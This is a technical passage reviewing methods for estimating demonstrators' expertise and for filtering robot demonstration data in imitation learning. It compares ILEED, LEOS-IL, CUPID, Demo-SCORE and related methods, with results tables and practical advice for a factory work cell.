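Here $\pi$ is the unknown good policy and $\rho_i(s)$ is the worker's expertise in that situation. An expertise of 1 means the worker follows the good policy exactly, and 0 means the worker picks actions at random. For a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, the method models a worker's actions as spreading more widely around the good ones as expertise falls.

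Expertise can vary with the situation, for instance between sorting and assembly. ILEED calculates it as

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big)$$

The list of numbers $f(s)$ describes how much each of several skills matters in the situation, and the list $\omega_i$ describes how strong the worker is in each skill. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm learns both lists from the data, so nobody has to name the skills.

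It learns them together with the policy, by maximising the likelihood of the recordings, or equivalently its logarithm:

$$\max_{\pi,f,\omega}\ \sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log P_i(a\mid s)$$

$D_i$ is everything worker $i$ recorded. A worker whose actions agree with the current policy gets a higher rating, and that worker's recordings then have more influence on the policy. If every rating is fixed at 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

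The paper gives an example of one situation with three possible actions. Demonstrator A takes the first action 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Demonstrator B takes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Behaviour cloning averages the two and learns 60%, 20% and 20%. ILEED can explain B's choices as those of someone with an expertise of 0.14 who guesses the rest of the time, so it can recover A's 80%.

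But the same numbers would also result if the good policy always took the first action, A's expertise were 0.7 and B's were 0.1, so both explanations have the same likelihood. A's rating is seven times B's in both, so we can trust the ranking here but not the ratings themselves. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can identify the one true policy if it is given the skills each situation requires and those skills overlap enough between situations. They give no such guarantee when it has to learn the skills from the data.

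### How well ILEED worked

ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Some of the largest gains came from simple grid worlds, where the researchers made weak demonstrators by adding random actions to a trained policy. Random actions are exactly the kind of error that the model assumes. In a world with moving obstacles and only one competent demonstrator in ten, behaviour cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91.

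Another simulated test supports rating people separately for each kind of task. Each of three demonstrators was expert in one task and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best single demonstrator scored 0.44 and behaviour cloning 0.10. A version of ILEED that gave each person a single rating overall scored 0.19.

The evidence from human demonstrators is weaker. Beliaev and colleagues used recordings of the nut-and-rod task by six operators. The dataset's creators had graded two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. The baseline was a form of behaviour cloning with a memory of recent moments.

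| Whose recordings | Robot success, cloning | Robot success, ILEED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two worse operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two okay operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two better operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

In the table, ILEED's gain over cloning is 7 or 8 points for two people of the same grade, 3 or 4 points for two grades together, and nothing for all six people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ILEED helped mainly by telling skilled people from unskilled ones. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the pattern may be chance. Still, ILEED only tied with cloning when trained on all six people's recordings, which is the case closest to the cell, where all the recordings are pooled. Cloning also had its best result with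 all six, so throwing out the weaker operators' recordings would have made the robot worse.

Beliaev and colleagues also tested their expertise estimates on about ten million online chess games. They sorted the players into five bands by official rating and estimated each band's expertise from its endgames. The estimates put the bands in the correct order, at 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. But each band pooled a huge number of games, and the top two estimates were almost equal. A hundred demonstrations from one worker would be too few to detect such small differences.

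### Guessing who produced each action

People's mistakes are rarely random. A worker who has learned an awkward grip will use it again and again. This is the main objection that Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise in *Imitating the Imperfect* to ILEED, which models mistakes as random actions. Their method, LEOS-IL, models them as actions from an unknown bad policy. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ draws a share $\alpha_i$ of actions from a good policy and the rest from the bad one. Both policies are the same for everyone, so demonstrators differ only in $\alpha_i$, which measures their expertise.

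The method begins with a guessing game. A classifier looks at a situation and an action and predicts who produced it. The names on the recordings supply the right answers, so this step needs no quality labels. The prediction has to pass through a single number $x$, the quality score, which stands for the probability that the action came from the good policy. If everyone supplied the same number of actions, and with the paper's default setting, which treats good and bad actions as equally common, the formula simplifies to

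$$P(\text{demonstrator } i\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)}{\sum_j\big[\alpha_j x+(1-\alpha_j)(1-x)\big]}$$

Suppose three workers fit a part into a housing. Worker A inserts it left side first 90% of the time, worker B 70% and worker C 20%. Assume for now that left-first is correct, so these percentages are also the workers' expertise. A left-first insertion has $x=1$, and the formula gives a 50% chance that A did it, 39% for B and 11% for C. A right-first insertion has $x=0$, and the chances become 8%, 25% and 67%. Training reverses this reasoning, and the classifier does best when it gives low scores to actions that look like C's and high scores to those that look like A's.

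The expertise levels are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts from random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the classifier with those values for a few passes over the data, then calculates the share of each person's actions that score above 0.5. That share becomes the person's new expertise level, and the cycle repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same level, the algorithm starts again from new random values. When expertise levels are equal, the formula gives every demonstrator the same probability regardless of the score, so the classifier has learned nothing about quality.

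At the end, an expert checks a few of the scored actions. If most of their labels are wrong, the algorithm reverses the scale.

The first stage of LEOS-IL uses only recordings. In the second, a simulated robot practises with the quality score as its reward. LEOS-IL adds the robot's attempts to its training data as examples of bad actions, which improves the scores while the robot is still a beginner.

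### Results with good and poor demonstrators

Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or swim. Each test had six simulated demonstrators, who each supplied 5,000 samples of a situation and the action taken in it. In the first test, the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 10% to 90%. In the second, all six had low expertise, between 5% and 15%. The table gives the reward each method's policy earned, next to the rewards of the good and bad policies that supplied the demonstrations.

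| Body | Good policy | Bad policy | Cloning, wide range | ILEED, wide range | LEOS-IL, wide range | LEOS-IL, everyone poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Half-cheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 195 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 554 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 2,962 |

ILEED beat cloning on two bodies and lost to it on the other two, which fits the objection that a model of random errors handles systematic ones poorly. The large lead of LEOS-IL is harder to interpret because its second stage ran for three million practice steps (200 rounds of 15,000), while ILEED and cloning had only the recordings. On the swimmer, ILEED and cloning reached rewards of 345 and 329 during training but ended with worse policies. Knowing when to stop would have required the true rewards. On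 the other three bodies, even their best policies stayed far behind LEOS-IL.

The first-stage results are therefore a better guide to what a company could learn from recordings alone. When the demonstrators' expertise varied widely, the method labelled more than 99.9% of actions correctly, and its expertise estimates on these bodies were off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

When all the demonstrators were poor, precision, the share of actions labelled good that really were good, fell to between 43% and 79%. The walker had the worst result. Of its 30,000 actions, 3,000 were good, and the method found 2,965 of them but also accepted 4,047 bad ones. Its accuracy was still 86%, because most of the actions were bad and the method correctly rejected most of those. A company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed that more than half of the actions labelled good were bad.

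The second stage raised precision to between 88% and 99.9%, but it is hard to use in a work cell. At ten actions a second, three million steps would keep a half-trained arm moving for 83 hours, which is reasonable in an accurate simulator but not beside people. The second stage also depended on the true share of good actions in the recordings, which a company would not know. In each round, the method treats a fixed share of the recorded actions as good, and Pan and colleagues set this share to the true value, which was 10% for the ant with poor demonstrators. When they set it to 15%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 3,663, and at 20% it fell to 1,757.

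The six demonstrators in the test with poor demonstrators were less skilled overall than those in the wide-range test, and also much more alike. Pan and colleagues blame the similarity for the result, and the formula supports their explanation. In the wide-range test, a bad action was nine times as likely to come from the worst demonstrator as from the best. In the other test, the chances were 18% for the worst and 16% for the best, so a bad action was almost no help in identifying who had produced it. The same problem should arise in reverse with ten workers who are all good. If their expertise ran from 85% to 95%, the model would probably reject many sound actions.

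In the hardest case, the walker's six demonstrators had true expertise levels of 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15%. The average estimates were 18, 21, 22, 25, 26 and 29%, which were far too high but in the right order.

### Which end of the scale is good

The example of the three workers assumed that left-first was the correct way to insert the part. Nothing in the recordings supports that assumption.

| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
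| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded left-first insertions | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Expertise if left-first is right | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Expertise if right-first is right | 10% | 30% | 80% |

In the first account, A is the best worker and C the worst, and the second reverses that order. Both predict that A inserts the part left-first 90% of the time, B 70% and C 20%, so they fit the recordings equally well. Recording another million insertions would not show which account is right, but one trusted label would. If someone who knows the job confirms that a left-first insertion is correct, only the first account remains.

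This is why LEOS-IL ends with an expert check. Without it, the method sorts actions into two groups but does not identify which group is good. Pan and colleagues used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

One query is enough when nearly all the labels are correct. For the walker with poor demonstrators, about 14% of the first-stage labels were wrong, so a single random query would have a 14% chance of reversing a correct scale. Taking a majority vote over five queries lowers that risk to about 2%. The company should draw the queries from all the recordings. If it checked only the actions labelled good, a natural step before training on them, it would find that 57% of the walker's were bad and would probably reverse a correct scale.

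ILEED needs no query because its lowest expertise level is random choice, which here means inserting the part left-first half the time. If left-first is right, no expertise level can explain C's 20%, so ILEED gives C a rating of 0 and fits C's recordings badly. If right-first is right, it fits A's and B's recordings badly instead. With equal numbers of recordings, the log-likelihood loss per insertion is 0.19 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so ILEED selects left-first as the right order.

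If we add two more workers who behave exactly like C, the loss for left-first triples to 0.58 while the loss for right-first stays at 0.45. ILEED's answer switches to right-first, even though neither the part nor the housing has changed. The method is in effect a vote that gives more weight to people who record more or are more consistent. Such a vote is often right, but the company should know that it is relying on one.

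In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call estimating expertise without any outside quality label "an inherently ill-posed problem", meaning that the data do not determine the answer. Their method starts from demonstrations that someone has graded as good, okay or bad, and learns to grade the rest. They tested it on 300 human demonstrations of the nut-and-rod task. With half of them graded, it picked out 43 of the 50 best demonstrations in the other half, where random selection would have found about 17. This evidence is stronger than the tests of LEOS-IL in one respect, because the demonstrators were people, but grading 150 demonstrations is much more work than one query.

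In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) use a different kind of outside information, a known score for how well each demonstration achieved the task. They add a second score for whether the robot can physically follow the movement, which comparing workers would not show.

### Shared errors and different methods

A trusted label settles the direction of the scale. It does not guarantee that the scale measures skill.

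One danger is that all the demonstrators share the same error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) extends ILEED to demonstrators whose goals are slightly wrong. The new method, IRLEED, estimates each person's random slips separately from any bias in what they are trying to achieve. In a simulated moon-landing task where demonstrators only slipped, ILEED's policy earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's reward. When the demonstrators were also biased, ILEED's ratio fell to 0.84, while IRLEED's was 1.34.

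The simulation drew each demonstrator's bias independently, so the biases tended to cancel out, but the ten workers' biases might not. If the same trainer taught all of them to leave too little clearance around the fixture, the shared mistake would look like the goal. In IRLEED, adding something to the common goal and subtracting it from every person's bias leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true goal. Comparing the workers with one another would not reveal the clearance problem, but an outside engineer could find it by measuring the clearance.

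A task may also have more than one good method. Suppose a part fits equally well from either side, and nine workers insert it left-first while a tenth inserts it right-first and succeeds every time. ILEED learns the majority's method and gives the tenth worker an expertise of 0, the same rating as someone who acts at random. If the company weights demonstrations by these ratings, it falsely rejects all of the tenth worker's.

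LEOS-IL has only one scale, so it has to put either left-first or right-first insertion at the bad end. The expert would honestly confirm that either method is good, so whichever one the query happens to show is rated good and the other becomes bad. Chance then decides whether nine good workers or one get the low rating. Checking several actions of each kind would expose the problem, because the expert would approve actions from both ends of the scale.

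The scale might even measure something unrelated to the work. The classifier is trained only to tell people apart using a single number, not to judge whether the part fits. In the simulations, demonstrators differed only in quality, but in a factory they also differ in height, speed, shift and the light at their bench. If the morning shift recorded in sunlight and the evening shift under lamps, the brightness of the image may be the easiest way to identify the demonstrator. The score would then separate the morning shift from the evening shift, and a single query would only determine which shift was rated as more skilled.

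The tests of LEOS-IL could not have revealed this, because Pan and colleagues created all six demonstrators by mixing the actions of an early and a late version of the same trained policy in different proportions. The demonstrators therefore shared the same good and bad behaviour, as the model assumes. Real workers have their own bad habits, and their errors come in runs, since a poor grip at the start spoils the next twenty movements. LEOS-IL has not been tested on human recordings, so its near-perfect scores show only how well it works when its assumptions hold.

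### A worker who chooses when to fail

All these models treat errors as accidents that happen at some steady rate, but a saboteur makes errors on purpose. Someone who spoils five demonstrations out of 100 and does the rest carefully could get an expertise estimate near 95%, well above that of an honest new hire, and the company would give the five harmful recordings extra weight. Rating each demonstrator separately for each kind of situation would help only if the harm showed up often enough in one kind to lower that rating.

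A crude saboteur is less of a threat. ILEED gives an expertise of 0 to someone who always does the opposite of nine consistent colleagues, and that person's recordings then have no effect on the policy. But several people acting together could outvote the others in ILEED. In LEOS-IL, whoever answers the query can reverse everyone's rating with a single false answer, so that person should not be one of the demonstrators. Methods built for hostile data instead assume that some contributors will choose whatever recordings do the most damage.

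### What the company can do with the estimates

The estimates for the ten workers are most useful for deciding whose demonstrations to examine first. The company should estimate expertise separately for sorting and assembly, and use the estimates only to rank the workers, because the numbers themselves are unreliable. It should also repeat the calculation from several random starting points. In one of the ILEED grid worlds, a single start produced a policy better than the average demonstrator in 37% of trials, while the most likely result of 20 starts did so in 84%.

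Before using the ranking, the company needs a trusted reference set large enough to show which end of the scale means better work and to test whether the scale tracks quality at all. One labeled clip can't provide that test, because even a meaningless score can be made to agree with it by reversing the scale. Someone accountable could pick 20 short clips from different demonstrations and both shifts, ten sound and ten unsound, including sound examples of every method in use. A score unrelated to quality would match at least 15 of the 20 labels, in one direction or the other, no more than about 4% of the time.

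The company can also check the ratings on the robot. For each task, it can train one policy on the highest-rated worker's demonstrations and one on the lowest-rated worker's, then run each policy 20 times. At a minute per rollout, the four policies take about 80 minutes of robot time, compared with 6.7 hours for testing all ten workers on both tasks. If the two policies for a task do equally well, the rating probably measures style, and the company should not use it to weight the recordings.

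A low rating is a reason to watch some of that worker's recordings and ask about them. The worker may be struggling, may have found a different method that works, or may be the only one doing the job correctly. The rating also applies to the worker, not to individual demonstrations, so it is little help in choosing which of the 100 demonstrations to keep. Influence-based filtering addresses that choice more directly by estimating how each demonstration changes what the trained robot does.

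## Removing demonstrations that make the robot worse

A worker with a high expertise estimate can still record demonstrations that the robot should not copy, and a struggling worker can record some of the most useful ones. The value of each recording depends on whether training on it makes the robot succeed more or less often.

### Successful recordings that do harm

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* gives the example of a robot learning to put a spoon in a rack. Some people pick the spoon up by the edge of its bowl. The recording ends in success, so a supervisor watching it would have no reason to reject it, but the grip is slippery and a robot that copies it with small errors may drop the spoon. In tests on a physical robot, the paper found similar problems with gripping a marker pen by the edge of its cap and with reaching for a strawberry from above instead of from the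 side, and a supervisor would have had no reason to reject those recordings either.

Filters that look for rough or unusual movement can miss such errors too. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* tested seven filters in a simple simulator, after spoiling 40% of the recordings by making the gripper open too early. A policy trained on all the recordings succeeded 36.0% of the time, against 62.7% for one trained only on clean recordings. The best filter, which compares each recording with its nearest neighbours, raised success to 48.0%. Another filter was nearly as good at spotting the spoiled recordings, but the policy trained on its selection reached only 37.3%. A smoothness filter tended to rate the spoiled recordings above the clean ones, and success fell to 27.3%. These are averages of three training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

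The direct way to judge a recording is to train the policy with and without it. For the cell's 1,000 recordings, that would take 1,001 training runs. Most removals would change the success rate far too little to detect in a practical number of rollouts.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a recorded demonstration without retraining the robot. It does this by estimating what would happen if the demonstration counted slightly more in training. Koh and Liang brought this older statistical tool to modern machine learning in 2017.

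Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the average prediction error on recording $i$ when the policy has the adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training on $n$ recordings minimises the average of these errors. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to recording $d$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_d(\theta)\Big]$$

At the minimum, the slope of the expression in brackets is zero. It has to stay zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, which determines how the policy moves:

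$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_d(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_d$ points in the direction that raises the error on recording $d$ fastest, so the minus sign means that extra weight moves the policy towards fitting that recording better. The Hessian matrix $H$ is the curvature of the average error. In directions of high curvature, moving the policy would quickly raise the error on the data as a whole, so the extra weight moves it less. Each recording starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$.

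Suppose ten people each record one spoon pickup, and the policy is a single number, the gripper's distance from the middle of the handle. Nine people grip at 0 mm and the tenth at 10 mm. If the error is half the squared distance, the policy learns the average, 1 mm. For the tenth recording, the gradient is $1-10=-9$ and the curvature is 1, so the policy moves by 9 mm per unit of extra weight. Removing the recording changes its weight by $\varepsilon=-0.1$, so the predicted shift is −0.9 mm, to 0.1 mm. Retraining without it would give 0 mm. If each millimetre off centre lowers the robot's success rate by three percentage points, the predicted gain from removal is 2.7 points and the true gain is 3.

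A real policy has millions of adjustable numbers, and its error surface is not a simple bowl, so both the curvature and the predicted effect of removing recordings are approximations. The prediction becomes less accurate as more recordings are removed together.

### From prediction errors to task success

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, so a useful score for a demonstration has to measure its effect on task success. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives every rollout a return $R$ of 1 for success and −1 for failure, then estimates how the expected return would change if a demonstration counted slightly more in training.

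Success can't be differentiated directly, because it depends on friction, contact and other physical effects for which there is no formula. But the policy affects the outcome only through the actions it chooses. Expected return therefore rises when actions from successful rollouts become more likely or actions from failed rollouts become less likely. Reinforcement learning has long used this fact to improve policies, and CUPID uses it to score recordings.

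For one action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$ during a rollout, and one recorded moment $(s,a)$, the action influence is

$$A\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a)$$

It estimates how much more likely the robot would be to repeat $a'$ if the recorded moment had more weight. CUPID adds these values up over a whole recording $d$ and over $m$ rollouts:

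$$\text{influence}(d)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R_j}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\text{rollout }j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in d}A\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of a recording, taken to be the same for all recordings. A recording scores high if it made the robot's actions in successful rollouts more likely, and low if it made the robot's actions in failed ones more likely. The company can then remove the lowest-scoring recordings.

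The scores are noisy when there are few rollouts. Suppose the inner sums, divided by $T$, come to 0.2 for a successful rollout and 0.6 for a failed one. The recording's influence is $(0.2-0.6)/2=-0.2$, so it looks harmful. If a third rollout succeeds and the corresponding value is 0.7, the influence becomes $(0.2-0.6+0.7)/3=0.1$, and the recording looks helpful. Agia and colleagues found that the quality of the selected recordings stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on a harder one with two arms. They argue that this many rollouts is enough because CUPID only has to rank helpful recordings above harmful ones.

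The calculation also needs shortcuts. Agia and colleagues compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximate the Hessian. They use diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, so the probability of an action is hard to compute. They substitute the squared size of the network's output, because the training error picked out recordings that had little to do with the rollout. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

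### What CUPID achieved

For each simulated task, Agia and colleagues used 300 human recordings from operators of different skill and 100 rollouts. How much filtering helped depended heavily on the task. For lifting a block, about 15% of the recordings were enough for the best performance. On the nut-and-rod task, removing almost any recording made the robot worse, including those from the weakest operators. On the two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the recordings, selected by a variant of CUPID that also penalises recordings with erratic influence, did better than a published policy trained on all 300.

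On a physical arm, the researchers limited themselves to 25 rollouts per task. In one task, the robot had to push a recycling bin under a shelf. Of the 120 recordings, 80 showed sliding the bin and 40 showed lifting it into position before pushing it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the recordings always slid the bin and always failed. The policy trained on CUPID's selection succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts, because a larger share of the selected recordings showed lifting the bin first.

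A method that favors the majority or consistent movement would have done the opposite. The CUPID variant with the extra penalty did favor consistent movement, and its robot kept sliding the bin. CUPID's success also depended on running the rollouts with the altered bin. Sliding might have worked with the original bin, and then nothing would have counted against it. The company should therefore run its scoring rollouts with the parts, trays and lighting the robot will work with.

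In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if it stood alone and upwards if another book lay on top. Most recordings with a white background showed the sideways pull, so the robot pulled sideways against a white background even when this made the upper book fall. CUPID raised success from 11 to 21 of 25 rollouts (44% to 84%) by removing many of the recordings of sideways pulls against a white background. Each of these recordings was sound and they did harm because there were so many of them, so a negative influence is not evidence that the demonstrator did anything wrong.

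An outside test of CUPID was less favourable. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version of CUPID with random removal and a simple rule that keeps the shortest recordings, using the nut-and-rod task.

| Recordings kept | CUPID | Shortest recordings | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 225 of 300 | 82.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| 150 of 300 | 77.2% | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 75 of 300 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

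The policy trained on all 300 recordings succeeded 79.7% of the time, and no filtered set was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. CUPID's lead over random choice was not significant either. CUPID took 36 hours on a graphics card to produce scores that were barely better than sorting by length. The scores were also unstable. When 75 recordings were selected using each of three separately trained policies, any two selections shared only about 28 recordings, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

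Agia and colleagues had also found that filtering did not help with the nut-and-rod task, so this does not refute their original results. Their large gains came from other tasks, on which *CuraEval* did not test CUPID. In the bin and bookshelf tasks, a particular strategy or combination of features made the robot fail. Another task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, needed precise movement. Its recordings ranged from steady and error-free to uneven, and CUPID raised the robot's success rate by 38% on average. Together, the two papers suggest that CUPID is worth using when the robot keeps failing in a recognisable way or the task demands precision, and much less so when even the weaker recordings help the robot.

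Scoring demonstrations takes much more computation for a vision-language-action model. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced it by compressing the gradients layer by layer and keeping only the main directions of variation. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut scoring time from 8,054.6 to 25.7 hours of processing. They then fine-tuned a model on 720 recordings of six physical tasks and tested it 25 times on each task.

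| Training set | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| All recordings | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by influence | 68.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by expert-defined quality | 47.3% |

The influence-based selection did much better than the other two selections. It produced 102 successes in 150 trials, compared with 90 for the full set, but that difference could be chance. The expert-defined standard did no better than random choice, so a reviewer's opinion of a recording is a poor substitute for testing the robot.

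### Learning from the robot's successes and failures

Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also uses rollouts but avoids the compute-heavy gradients. The researchers train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it at several stages of training. They then train a small classifier to predict from the robot's joint positions at a single moment whether a rollout succeeded or failed. The classifier gives each moment of a demonstration a probability of success, and Demo-SCORE discards the demonstration if its average is below the average for the rollouts.

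If failed rollouts often hold the spoon by its edge, recordings with that grip get a low average, even if nobody has noticed or described the grip. The threshold also determines how much to remove, which ranged from 16% to 67% in tests on a simulated nut-and-rod task.

In those tests, *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* mixed recordings from a skilled person with scripted ones that used other grips. Average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. The classifier learned from 300 rollouts and was checked on another 100 from a later stage of training. With 30 rollouts for learning and 50 for checking, success was still 92.0%. Without the check, success fell to 88.5%. On four tasks with physical robot arms, 100 to 125 rollouts per task were enough to raise success by 15 to 40 percentage points. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, success rose from 0% to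 20%.

These mixtures suited Demo-SCORE because their strategies put the arm in visibly different positions. Agia and colleagues found it relatively ineffective when recordings differed in skill, because successful and failed rollouts passed through similar positions. Demo-SCORE can't work at all if the robot always fails, as it did with the altered bin, unless someone can give partial credit for completing steps, as the researchers did for the jellybeans.

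Demo-SCORE can also treat something that merely accompanies failure as its cause. In the bookshelf task, the failures happened when a second book lay on top, so the classifier associated that book with failure. Discarding recordings that contained it would have removed the examples the robot needed. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE. On the physical robot, Agia and colleagues gave it 25 rollouts from a single stage of training, which left out the check across stages that had proved so important.

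### Comparing recordings with checked examples

A company that can't spare the arm for rollouts can use a trusted reference set instead. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score a recorded moment by whether learning from it would also help the policy predict the reference recordings:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in\text{reference set}}\ g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action, scaled to length 1. The score is close to 1 if the recorded moment and some reference moment would change the policy in the same direction. The method leaves out the Hessian to save computation. It takes the best match instead of the average because most reference moments are irrelevant to any given action. For example, a reference moment of reaching for a part doesn't help in judging how someone tightens a screw. A recording's final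 score is the average over its moments, and the company keeps the highest-scoring recordings.

Lee and colleagues used ten successful recordings as the reference set. In a simulated test with 100 successful and 100 failed recordings of moving a can, 99.4% of the data their method selected came from successful recordings. A policy trained on that data succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. On a physical arm picking up a banana, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best competitor.

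These results matter less for the cell than they seem to, because both datasets included failed recordings (100 of 200 in simulation and 40 of 100 on the physical arm) that a supervisor could have removed by looking at the outcome. The company's harder problem is finding successful demonstrations that are still bad for training.

Lee and colleagues also scored recordings without a reference set. They ran a cabinet-opening policy 20 times, with 5 successes and 15 failures, then scored each recording higher the more it resembled the successes and lower the more it resembled the failures. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring of 150 recordings did better than one trained on all of them.

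Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, tested Quality over Quantity on a different problem, choosing recordings of other tasks to supplement a few recordings of the target task. It beat random selection in only two of five settings. When they repeated the scoring with a different random seed, the influence-based methods chose sets that overlapped by only 40% to 55%. The researchers were promoting their own method, and picking useful recordings from other tasks is harder than filtering recordings of one task. Even so, a single scoring run is weak grounds for deleting recordings.

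*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with the reference set more specific by matching each recorded moment with reference moments that look similar and have a similar instruction. It scores the moments during one pass of training instead of at the end. It decides how many recordings to remove by using a statistical test to check whether the scores form one group or two. If there is one group, the company keeps everything, and if there are two, it removes the recordings that probably belong to the lower-scoring group. On recordings by non-experts using physical robots, success rose from 35.0% to 67.5%. In the rerun by Jeong and colleagues, RoboDrop beat random selection in four of five settings, though by no more than 3.4 points.

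PICKER, a method proposed by Jeong and colleagues, needs no training. It runs an existing pretrained policy on every recording and measures how the policy's predictions differ from what the person did. A recording scores well if the policy makes the same kind of error on it as it does in similar situations in the reference recordings, because correcting one error should help to correct the other. Processing 4,500 recordings took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and repeated selections overlapped by 90%. In a test on simulated recordings by operators of mixed skill, 76% of the recordings PICKER chose came from the top grade, compared with 30% for random selection. Policies trained on PICKER's selections succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for random selections. All the tests were in simulation, and Jeong and colleagues expect the scores to mean little if the pretrained policy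 is very bad at the task.

### What a filter can throw away

Every filter reduces coverage, the range of situations for which the robot has an example. In the *CuraEval* test, keeping only a quarter of the recordings lowered success by about 17 points, whether they were selected by CUPID or at random. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* acknowledges that Demo-SCORE may narrow the range of situations the policy can handle, and recommends it for the final stage of training but not for pretraining.

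The most worrying recordings to lose are those that show recoveries. Suppose a part jams in one attempt out of 50, and a few recordings show a worker freeing a jammed part. The chance of seeing no jam is 60% in 25 rollouts and still 13% in 100, so with 25 rollouts those recordings would probably get no credit. If a part does jam and the robot copies the recovery but fails, the formula counts the failure against those recordings. In the rope-tying task, the low-quality recordings included retries and recoveries. CUPID removed many low-quality recordings and the robot improved, but 25 ordinary rollouts could not have shown whether the robot had become worse at handling rare trouble.

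The worker with an unusual method faces a similar risk. If one worker in ten inserts the part from the other side and the robot copies that method in a tenth of its attempts, only two or three of 25 rollouts will use it. One unlucky failure could then cause most of that worker's recordings to be wrongly rejected. With a reference set, the risk is that nobody included the method in the set. Because Quality over Quantity uses the best match, one or two good reference examples of each method may be enough to protect the recordings that use it.

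Removing whole recordings is a safer starting point than removing only the bad parts, for which the evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that choosing individual moments selected too many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to them, which made the policy worse. In the Demo-SCORE tests, filtering short stretches worked about as well as filtering whole recordings.

None of these methods offers much protection against a backdoor, which need not affect ordinary rollouts or the match with clean reference recordings.

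### Choosing a method for the cell

The company should filter the 500 sorting recordings and the 500 assembly recordings separately.

| Method | What it needs for each task | What it returns | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUPID | 25–100 rollouts, and about as much computing as training | A score for each recording | Scores change from run to run |
| Demo-SCORE | 80–125 rollouts from several stages of training, including successes and failures | A decision to keep or discard | Confuses the circumstances of failure with its cause |
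| Quality over Quantity | About 10 checked recordings, and gradients for every recorded moment | A ranking | Rejects methods missing from the reference set |
| RoboDrop | A small set of checked recordings and one extra pass of training | A ranking and, optionally, how many to remove | Rejects methods missing from the reference set |
| PICKER | A few checked recordings and a suitable pretrained policy | A ranking within minutes | Depends on how well the pretrained policy knows the task |

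The first step is to train the robot on all the demonstrations and run it 100 times per task, which takes 100 minutes if each run lasts a minute. If it succeeds almost every time, the company should keep all the demonstrations. In the *CuraEval* experiments, training on all the recordings of an easy task gave 96.7% success, and no filter improved on that significantly.

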